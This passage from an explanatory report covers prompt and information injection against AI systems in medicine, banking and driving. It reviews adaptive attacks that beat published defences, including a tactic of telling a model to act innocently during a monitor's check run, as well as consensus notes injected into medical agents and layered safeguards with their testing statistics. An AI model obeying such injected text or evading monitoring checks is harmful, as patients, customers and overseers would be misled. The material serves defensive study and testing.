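A lower-ranked source can narrow the model's options but cannot overrule a higher-ranked one. If a clinic's system prompt forbids any change of dose, a retrieved letter's instruction to double the dose has no effect. Under a literal reading of this rule, though, the model would still follow an injected instruction that no higher-ranked source forbids.

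The team trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts between instructions, such as a user demanding a PIN that the model had been instructed to keep secret. An attacking model wrote each conflicting message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it. A short program then checked whether the answer obeyed the higher-priority instruction. Some tasks penalised needless refusals, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything.

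The team then paid 127 people to attack both the original model and the trained one. They succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original and 11.7 per cent against the trained model. When a second copy of the trained model checked the answers, the rate fell to 7.1 per cent. The testers made about 52 attempts per task, and a single attempt on the trained model succeeded only 0.4 per cent of the time, so an attacker with few tries would do much worse. The training left the model's science and mathematics scores roughly unchanged, but it slightly lowered ratings of the model's ordinary conversation.

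OpenAI later scaled up this approach by training an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defending models. It rewarded the attacker for successful injections and the defenders for finishing their original tasks. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement, reports that the attacker found a working injection against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people. GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, fails on only 0.05 per cent of its direct injections. That result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle an attacker it had not trained against. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) call robustness "far from solved" in the full paper.

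Ranking also does little against information injection, which contains no instruction to overrule.

### Attacks designed around the defence

Many defences looked nearly perfect when their designers tested them on a fixed list of known attacks, but an adaptive attacker revises each attempt after seeing how the defended system responds. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) traces the standard of testing defences against such attackers to work by Tramèr and colleagues on altered images.

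Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, applied it to 12 published defences for language models. They used automated search, attackers trained by trial and error, and a competition with more than 500 people. For most of the 12 defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table shows some of the 12 that were meant to stop prompt injection.

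| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known kinds of attack | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections with a separate model | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a separate model | 71% |
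| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against the defences in the first row and 2 per cent of the time against MetaSecAlign.

The defences failed for related reasons. Training on a list of attacks taught the model to resist those attacks, but real attackers can use others. Repeating the user's request didn't help when the injected text presented the malicious action as a step needed to fulfil that request. The detectors were neural networks too, so an attacker could search for text that fooled both the detector and the model. Successful texts often looked like routine office policy, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many real policies. MELON depended on the attacker not knowing about its second run. An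 attacker who knew about it could inject text telling the model to behave innocently in that run.

These attackers had advantages, including large computing budgets and, when attacking detectors, a confidence score after each try. Someone who can only send one forged letter to a hospital has neither. Smaller tests have found smaller effects. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), for example, the average attack success rate against defended versions of the small model Qwen3-4B rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones.

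Newer models resist known attacks much better than older ones. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) summarises a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and succeeded against every model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by autumn 2026, attacks reused from that competition succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

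Kurakin's team at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker. Sixteen copies of a model work in eight teams, share notes and make up to 320 attempts in total to get one specific tool call from the target. The call is harmless and unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a blood pressure reading when the user asked to book a tutor. The test therefore measures whether the target ignores injected instructions rather than whether it recognises harm.

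| Target model | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker in all these tests. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked, Argon resisted every scenario for 150 attempts. A good result therefore soon goes out of date, because attackers get better models while the target stays the same. The team switched off Google's separate filters, and a model might refuse a harmful action more often than a harmless one, so these are not failure rates for a finished product. But they are current, and even the best-defended model tested failed in a third of scenarios against a persistent attacker.

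### Medical agents that read the same record

In medicine, several agents could in principle correct each other, as doctors do in a case conference. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested this on two published designs. MDAgents assigns each case to one agent or a team, depending on the case's complexity. In MedAgents, specialist agents discuss each case until they agree. The researchers ran both designs on Qwen3.8-27B and compared them with a single model. They repeated the main tests, without MedAgents, on Llama-3.3-70B.

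The main test used 591 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. At the end of the patient's record, the attacker added one passage arguing for a wrong option chosen at random. Two of the eight kinds of passage gave the model an instruction. In the other six, the attacker tried to persuade the model, for example with an invented study or a note reporting that specialists had reached a consensus. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's answer from the right option to the wrong one the passage argued for.

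| Defence | Single model, Qwen | MDAgents, Qwen | MedAgents, Qwen | Single model, Llama | MDAgents, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 26.8% | 21.7% | 52.2% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 20.1% | 18.7% | 11.4% | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 18.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 36.3% |
| PromptArmor (finds and removes injections) | 14.3% | 15.0% | 9.9% | 17.7% | 23.9% |
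| Check against findings | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 7.4% |

Working in a group helped a little on Qwen and made things worse on Llama. A majority vote corrects errors only if the voters make different ones. If three agents each have a 30 per cent chance of error, the majority is wrong 22 per cent of the time when they err independently, but still 30 per cent of the time when the same passage misleads all three together. In MDAgents on Llama, most of the team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of records without an attack and in almost two-thirds under attack, when every agent had read the same injected text.

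The existing defences mostly looked for instructions. PromptGuard 2 detected both kinds of passage containing instructions every time but had no effect on the persuasive passages. Records it flagged also received no answer. With the best existing defence against it, the false consensus note still succeeded in 31 per cent of cases for MDAgents on Qwen and 44 per cent on Llama. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, still followed the attacker in 54.7 per cent of cases in MDAgents. Its accuracy without an attack was 61.9 per cent, compared with 81.4 per cent for ordinary Llama.

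However, the researchers found that when an attack had succeeded, the same model rejected the false passage 84 to 89 per cent of the time if asked separately whether the patient's findings supported it. Their defence runs this check routinely after the system's first answer.

1. A small model labels each sentence as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or a judgement, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
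2. A larger model asks whether any judgement in the record supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model checks every judgement against the findings and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer.
4. The program deletes the judgements that fail, and the system decides again.

In one example, a false consensus note led MDAgents to recommend only reassurance for a newborn exposed to HIV. The check deleted the note, and the system went back to recommending preventive medication. Across the exam questions, the defence cut the attack success rate to between 4 and 7 per cent and changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point when there was no attack. On MPIB, the benchmark of medical injections described earlier, it lowered the share of harmful answers from 27–34 per cent to 12–20 per cent. The defence costs about $2 per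 1,000 records.

The defence also deletes good advice. When the researchers added a true note supporting the right answer, MDAgents' accuracy on Qwen rose from 89 to 98 per cent without the defence, but only to 93 per cent with it. On the hardest questions, true notes raised accuracy from 37 to 83 per cent without the defence and to 52 per cent with it. The checker keeps a judgement only if the model can confirm it, so it tends to remove a specialist's opinion when it would help most.

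Adaptive attacks weakened the protection considerably. In a test on 100 questions with Qwen, passages written to defeat one step of the defence succeeded in 3 to 14 per cent of cases, against 19 to 52 per cent without the defence. An attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the passage up to five times succeeded in 27 to 35 per cent, against 54 to 84 per cent without the defence. That attacker did not know about the defence, and the study did not test an attacker who knew about it and could also keep revising the passage. The figure of 4 to 7 per cent therefore applies to an attacker who writes one passage in advance.

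### False findings and provenance

The check assumes that the patient's findings are true, so an attacker could exploit it by adding an invented blood test result. The first step would label the result a finding, and the third would approve any treatment that fits it. Sakib and colleagues put this outside the scope of their defence and say that such data need checking at the source.

A provenance check tests whether data came from its claimed source and is unchanged. In the usual method, a laboratory's computer uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature from the test result. The hospital verifies the signature with a matching public key, and verification fails if anyone has changed the result or if it came from someone without the secret key. The check doesn't evaluate the content, so better wording doesn't help the attacker. It could detect a glucose reading altered on its way to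 the phone, a scan changed in the hospital's archive, or a forged letter from another clinic.

A valid signature shows where data came from but not whether they are true. An intruder who controls the computer attached to an eye camera could alter the image before the computer signs it. A dishonest clinic can sign its own doctored photograph of a mole. The phones in Simon Weckert's wagon were real and reported their true positions, and the false report of explosions at the White House came from the Associated Press's own account. The payment description that misled Bunq's assistant arrived through a genuine transfer. There, provenance would help only if the bank used it to treat a stranger's text differently from its own.

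Some inputs carry no evidence of where they came from. Chang and colleagues point out that a genuine road-closure notice and a malicious one reach a robot's camera as the same kind of pixels. The robot would have to confirm the closure another way, for instance by checking a signed list from the road authority. None of the experiments described here measures how much such checks would reduce successful attacks, or how many genuine letters, readings and notices would fail them because the sender could not sign.

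## Checks between the model's output and the action

Some false inputs will pass every screen and mislead the model, and the harm they do then depends on the rest of the decision path. Suppose an attacker targets 20 decisions, the model gets 30 per cent of them wrong, and a later check catches 80 per cent of the wrong outputs:

20 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.80) = 1.2

On average, about one harmful act gets through instead of six, but the chance of at least one getting through is still 71 per cent (1 − 0.94²⁰). This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but a single false feed can make them correlated.

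### Limits on doses, orders and speeds

An action limit is a rule outside the model that blocks any action beyond a fixed size or type. It works only if someone knows in advance which actions are dangerous and the model's output cannot change the rule. Comparing two numbers takes far less than a millisecond, so a limit can protect even the fastest decisions. It also works regardless of how the attacker misled the model, which is why Doctronic's list of drugs it can renew was a good response to the OxyContin demonstration.

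*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* describes two kinds of dose limit in pumps that deliver drugs into a vein. A hard limit requires the clinician to reprogram the pump or stop using its dose-checking software. A soft limit only warns, so the clinician can confirm the dose and carry on. Staff who see too many needless warnings start to override them by habit.

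According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a Citigroup trader meant to sell shares worth $58 million in May 2022 but created an order for $444 billion by mistake. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and passed the other $189 billion to a trading algorithm, and the bank wrongly sold $1.4 billion of shares. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* counts 711 alerts, of which only 65 were hard blocks. The trader could easily click through the rest. A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped the whole order, and the bank's New York desk already had one.

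An attacker who knows the limit can stay under it. If an insulin pump allows up to 5 units per dose, four doses of 4.9 units deliver 19.6 units without exceeding the limit. A limit on the total over several hours would stop this. Similarly, the driver-assistance software openpilot limits acceleration to 2 metres per second squared, but if the system overestimates the gap ahead, the car can hit the next vehicle while accelerating gently.

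### Confirmation from a source the attacker doesn't control

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attack on openpilot in which a printed patch on the vehicle ahead can make the software overestimate the distance to it. The simulation replaced real patches with distance errors of the size that earlier patches had caused, up to 38 metres. If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 9 metres per second, the driver has 2.2 seconds to avoid a collision, but with 38 metres added, the software calculates 6.4 seconds.

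Without safety systems, all 120 simulated runs of this attack ended in an accident. Automatic emergency braking prevented every accident when it had its own sensor, but only 19 per cent when it used the same false distance as the rest of the car. The braking program was identical in both tests, so its protection came almost entirely from the separate sensor. When the attack affected steering, emergency braking with its own sensor prevented only 41 per cent of accidents.

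A second sensor can confirm a reading within a fraction of a second. Calling a customer on a number the bank already holds, or waiting for another news agency to confirm a report, takes minutes. To get past these checks, an attacker must corrupt both sources or choose a claim that nobody can confirm yet. Breaking news suits the second approach because a true exclusive also has only one source at first.

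A second language model can check the output quickly and cheaply but may make the same mistakes as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

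Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

*P*(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the checkers' error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, both are wrong 0.5 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and 5 per cent of the time if their errors overlap as much as possible. In the team's tests, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation but barely changed the share of false claims that both accepted. That share fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one method of reading the models' internal activity and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.

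In the example of 20 attacked decisions, suppose 30 per cent of attacks mislead the model and 20 per cent mislead the check. The average number of harmful acts is 1.2 if *ρ* is 0, and 2.1 if *ρ* is 0.25, the figure Gorbett and colleagues measured for the models' text answers. Their models judged ordinary claims, and a false report written to deceive both the model and the check could make their errors overlap more.

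The risk changes again if all 20 decisions rely on one feed, because a single false item may then mislead the model in all 20 or in none. The check may likewise fail in all of them or in none.

| What the decisions share | Average harmful acts | Chance of all 20 at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | Practically none |
| One feed, with a check whose errors are independent of the model's | 1.2 | 6% |
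| One feed, with a check that reads it too and whose errors overlap completely | 4 | 20% |

The average is unchanged in the second row, so a manager who looked only at averages would miss the danger. A bank can absorb one bad order more easily than 20 at once. The last row is the extreme case, but it resembles a fleet whose vehicles and control room all use the same false traffic data.

### What happens when people review wrong advice

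A reviewer needs time, evidence other than the model's answer, and the authority to reject that answer. Even with all three, people often accept wrong advice, which researchers call automation bias.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians from nine US states chose treatments for patients in hospital with severe breathing problems. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and six with it. For the conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62 per cent of the time on their own and 50 per cent after seeing its predictions.

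Training doesn't stop physicians from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Using the AI was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants used it.

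The largest effect comes from an earlier mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust. Real systems build trust in the same way, and an attacker can exploit that trust after months of good results.

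A later experiment found a much smaller effect. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. In about 7 per cent of assessments, the experts abandoned a correct estimate after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

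The figures vary partly because the studies measure different things. Rosbach and colleagues counted only correct judgements that the AI reversed, whereas the mammogram figures include images that the radiologists would have rated wrongly anyway. An attacker can instead choose an easy case, which the reviewer would normally judge correctly. The reviewer is then more likely to notice the error, but more of the harm is due to the attack.

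There is less evidence from finance. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals choose between job or loan applicants in 2023. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. Detailed reasons from the AI may not help either. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent sometimes departed from a fraud classifier's result, and its coherent explanations for doing so inspired misplaced confidence.

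A warning about the particular case seems more useful than a general one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the true gain could be from 1.4 to 13.9. The researchers planted errors only in ChatGPT's recommendations. If an attacker put a false test result in the patient's record, all four models might read it and the rating could still be green.

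### How long each decision can wait

A human can review a decision only if the decision can wait. The times in this table for payments, orders and routine scans are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Decision | Time available | Checks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment or market order | Milliseconds to about a second | Limits, a second automated score |
| Moving vehicle | Seconds | Limits, a separate sensor, an alert driver |
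| Tissue sample during surgery | 15 to 20 minutes | Review by a pathologist |
| Routine scan | Minutes to hours | Review, a second reader, earlier scans |

In Chen and colleagues' simulations of attacks on a car's steering, drivers who reacted in one second prevented 78 per cent of accidents, while those who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40 per cent. They assume that an average driver reacts in 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 miles an hour travels 56 metres. Checks can also interfere with each other. When the attack affected both distance and steering, a driver acting alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents. Adding command limits and emergency braking lowered the rate to between 50 and 52 per cent, mainly because the braking system overrode the driver.

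Surgery allows more time. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) puts the usual time for a diagnosis from a frozen tissue sample at 15 to 20 minutes. Its AI model took a median of 84 seconds per sample, which leaves most of that time for a pathologist to check the result.

Delay is safe when the present state is safe and waiting doesn't make it worse. A bank can usually hold a large transfer to a new recipient for an hour, but the same delay could leave a traveller without a hotel room. A routine scan can wait until tomorrow, but a scan for a suspected stroke is urgent. Pausing an insulin pump for a few minutes is usually safer than giving a suspicious dose, because nobody can remove the insulin once it's given, but many hours without insulin would endanger the patient.

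### When the fallback fails

When the system can't make a decision safely, it uses a fallback, such as waiting, stopping or handing over to a person. A fallback needs a state that stays safe for long enough and people with the capacity to take over.

Handing a case to a clinician can itself change their judgement. Jabbour and colleagues also tested a version of their AI that hid its wrong predictions and told the clinician that it was deferring to them. Accuracy recovered only from 50 to 55 per cent. Clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so a real system, which wouldn't detect all of its errors, would probably do worse.

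A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 overloaded a human check on automated decisions without any attacker. Waymo's driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and some of the delays added to congestion. The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, recorded that the surge also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency crews. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure".

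Suppose remote workers can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If a shared fault raises the number of requests to 20 a minute for half an hour, 300 cars will be waiting at the end, and the last will wait another 30 minutes. An attacker who could cause such a surge could delay the cars without making any of them choose wrongly. Stopped vehicles can also block one another, as Stanford CIS noted from pictures of the power cut, so staff may have to free them in a particular order.

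The right fallback depends on what happens if the system does nothing. *Deliverance AI's CEO says no agent platform can stop every hijacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a product that controls AI agents at banks and blocks requests by default if a safety check is down. Blocking is reasonable for most transfers, but a pump that controls a patient's blood pressure may not be able to stop safely, so *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* suggests a "safe mode" with a fixed infusion rate and loud alarms. Deliverance's chief executive would not say what had triggered a stop or a human approval in any customer's live system, so there is no evidence yet of how well the company's controls work.

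### The cost of false stops

Stopping an action is worthwhile on average if the probability *p* that it is harmful satisfies

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

where *F* is the cost of a false stop and *H* is the harm from letting a bad action through. If refusing an honest customer costs a bank 20 and a fraudulent payment costs it 900, the threshold is about 2.2 per cent.

Suppose the bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and a check stops 80 per cent of the frauds and 0.5 per cent of the honest payments. It stops 800 frauds and 4,995 honest payments, so about 14 per cent of the stops are correct, and the check saves far more than it costs. If the check were used only against ten calculated attacks, it would stop eight of them and about 5,000 honest payments. Only 0.16 per cent of the stops would be correct, and the check would cost far more than it saved. A check against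 rare attacks is therefore much easier to justify if it also catches ordinary fraud and mistakes, as a limit on total order value would have done at Citigroup.

*F* is harder to estimate in medicine and transport because it can rise sharply with time and the number of simultaneous stops. One idle taxi costs its operator a few fares. Waymo had about 1,000 taxis in San Francisco, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stationary cars could block emergency crews after an earthquake or fire. If one false feed can stop the whole fleet, the operator has to count that possibility against each rule that tells a car to stop.

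## How a deployed system is tested against attack

An operator that has set up limits, checks and fallbacks still needs to know how often an attack gets past all of them. Published success rates come from other models, inputs and attackers, so the operator has to test its own system with the prompts, data sources and limits it will have in use.

### Drawing the path and fixing the attacker

Testers first draw the decision path and list who can write to each input. The clinic's medicine assistant described earlier, for example, might send its recommendations through a fixed dose limit and then to a pharmacist.

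| Input | Who can write to it | Attacks to test |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's question | The patient, or malicious software in the patient's browser | Direct prompt injection |
| Referral letters | Other clinics, or a forger | Indirect prompt injection, invented test results |
| Guideline library | Publishers, library staff | Information injection |
| System prompt | The clinic and its software supplier | None, if the test covers only outsiders |

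The list of inputs to test has to include every field the model reads. At Bunq, the vulnerable field was the payment description, which any stranger could fill in by sending a two-cent payment.

The tester then writes a threat model for each kind of attacker. One attacker might be a patient who wants a drug that a doctor would refuse, sees only the assistant's answers, can change only their own messages and gets ten tries before the clinic suspends the account. Raff and colleagues judge full-knowledge attacks impractical against the average company, so the limited attacker is usually the right one for deciding whether to release a system. The tester reports the full-knowledge result separately as the worst case. A vendor that ships its model to customers should use the full-knowledge attacker for both the release decision and the worst case.

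### Choosing attacks

Published attacks are easy to run and show whether an old weakness has come back. They are not enough, because many defences that stopped nearly all fixed attacks failed against attacks adapted to them. Testers therefore need a description of the system's defences and enough attempts to revise their attacks.

It also helps to keep one family of attacks secret from the developers. In MPIB, the medical prompt-injection benchmark, every family appears in both the training and the test data, so the benchmark doesn't measure resistance to unfamiliar families, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The clinic's tester could withhold all the attacks that contain invented medical test results while the developers adjust the defences, and use them only in the final test.

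### Measuring the whole system

For an attack to do harm, the malicious input must reach the model, the model must give a wrong output, and the later checks must miss it:

*P*(harm) = *P*(reaches model) × *P*(model misled, if reached) × *P*(checks miss it, if model misled)

Suppose a forged guideline reaches the assistant in 20 per cent of attempts and misleads it in 40 per cent of those, and the resulting error gets past the dose limit and the pharmacist in 25 per cent of the cases where the assistant is misled. The harm rate is then 2 per cent of attempts. MPIB measures only the second of these three rates, which is how often a forged guideline misleads the assistant once it has reached it.

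Trials of the complete system can reveal problems that tests of its separate parts miss, such as a filter that deletes a warning the pharmacist would have noticed. But at a harm rate of 2 per cent, 300 trials would produce only about six harmful acts, too few to show which part fails most often, so testers should also test the parts separately. Few pharmacists would have time to review thousands of planted errors, so the estimate of how often they catch errors will usually come from a much smaller sample.

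Testers must also grade how harmful each wrong output is, because attacks with similar success rates can differ greatly in how much severe harm they cause. Large tests use a language model as the judge, and it needs testing too. Lee and colleagues compared three candidate judges on 150 graded cases and chose one that recognised 75 per cent of the most severe cases and always gave a verdict in the required format. In the main experiment, however, more than a quarter of its verdicts were unreadable, so the small trial did not reliably predict its behaviour at scale. Missed cases also lower the measured rate of severe harm. If a judge finds only 75 per cent of severe answers and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 3 per cent means a true rate of 4 per cent.

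### Five measures to report together

The table compares two hypothetical versions of the clinic's assistant.

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 12% | 3% |
| Severe-harm rate under attack | 1% | 1% |
| Correct answers to ordinary questions | 94% | 91% |
| Genuine documents blocked by mistake | 0.1% | 2% |
| Time added to the slowest 1% of answers | 0.5 seconds | 6 seconds |

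Version B has the better result in the first row, but it prevents no additional severe harm compared with version A. It also gives about 300 more wrong answers per 10,000 ordinary questions and blocks about 190 more genuine documents per 10,000.

All five figures must come from the same version of the system with the same settings. Otherwise a developer could report the attack success rate with a strict filter and the false-alarm rate with a lenient one. The slowest response times are more informative than the average. A payment check that takes 50 milliseconds for 98 per cent of payments and three seconds for the rest averages only 109 milliseconds, but if the payment network allows one second, 2 per cent of payments will fail.

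### What zero successes in 300 trials means

Suppose the tester runs 300 independent trials and no attack succeeds. The true success rate *p* could still be above zero. Its 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which 300 failures in a row would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1.0%

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this bound. A single success in 300 trials would raise it from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

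A rate of 1 per cent is low for one attempt but high for a persistent attacker. With 200 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A system could therefore get through the 300-trial test without a single failure and still be likely to fail against someone who keeps trying.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is often unrealistic. If the 300 trials consist of 30 forged letters tried ten times each, and the model always reacts to a given letter in the same way, the tester effectively has only 30 trials and the upper bound is 9.5 per cent. An attacker's repeated attempts can also be related. In the human test of OpenAI's trained GPT-5-Mini described earlier, single attempts succeeded 0.4 per cent of the time and testers made about 52 attempts per task. If the attempts had been independent, attacks would have succeeded on about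 19 per cent of tasks, but they succeeded on only 11.7 per cent, probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than the formula predicts.

A developer can also pass by luck. If attacks succeed against a system 1 per cent of the time, it has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials. If the developer tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The test report should therefore include every run, and the final test should use attacks that the developer hasn't seen.

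The 300 trials are a sample of the attacks that the tester knew how to make, so the 1 per cent upper bound and the 87 per cent apply only to attacks of those kinds. If all 300 used injected instructions, the result does not show how well the system resists forged test results. An attacker with a new method might succeed on the first try. More trials would make the estimate more precise but would not extend it to new methods.

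The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. To show that the hospital detector described earlier met its target of one false alarm in 105,000 clean documents, the tester would have to run it on about 315,000 clean documents without a false alarm.

### Setting an acceptance level and repeating the test

The operator should decide what is acceptable before seeing any test results. The number of tries an attacker gets matters a great deal. Suppose a clinic will accept at most a 5 per cent chance that an attacker gets severely harmful advice past every check.

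| Tries before the attacker is stopped | Highest acceptable success rate per try | Independent trials needed, with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.026% | About 11,700 |
| 10 | 0.51% | About 585 |

Suspending an account after ten suspicious messages is much easier than running 11,000 more trials, but it works only if the attacker can't easily open another account.

The operator has to repeat the test after each change of model, prompt or data source. A new data source lets new people write to the input. A new prompt can matter as much as a new model. Attacks on the sorting robot succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini 2.5 Flash when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule. Raff and colleagues point out that retraining a model every quarter can spoil an attack built for the previous version. But frequent changes also make the previous test results less reliable.

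Operators also need to retest an unchanged system when stronger attackers become available, as the results for Gemini 4 Argon showed.

### NIST's classification and Article 15

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, which NIST publishes as AI 100-2, is a useful checklist for the threat model. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the kind of machine learning, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The report is a classification, so a system can't pass or fail it. The latest edition is from March 2025, so testers will have to add newer attacks themselves. NIST has since noted an error that it may correct in a future revision.

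The main legal requirement in Europe is Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes changes in a model's output caused by an attacker from those with other causes, such as a shift in the data. Article 15 similarly deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5. The measures under paragraph 5 must, where appropriate, prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

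The article sets no maximum attack success rate. Paragraph 5 refers to "unauthorised third parties", so it is unclear how far it covers anyone entitled to supply the input, such as a clinic that alters its own patient's photograph before sending it to an insurer.

Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the supporting standards were late. The amended dates, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), depend on the kind of system:

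- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged scan classifier that nobody has tested under Article 15.

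Under the amendments, a system will also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The Commission can also limit requirements for a product if the safety law covering that product gives at least equal protection. Machinery has moved out of the main high-risk regime. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, equivalent requirements should apply through machinery law by 2 August 2028.

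### The supporting standards

Companies can use a technical standard to show that they comply with the act. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission first reviews the standard and then lists it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a system that meets the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
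| EN 18286 | Quality management by the provider | Published in July 2026, listed in October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems | Draft, with publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft, with comments closed on 6 January 2026 |
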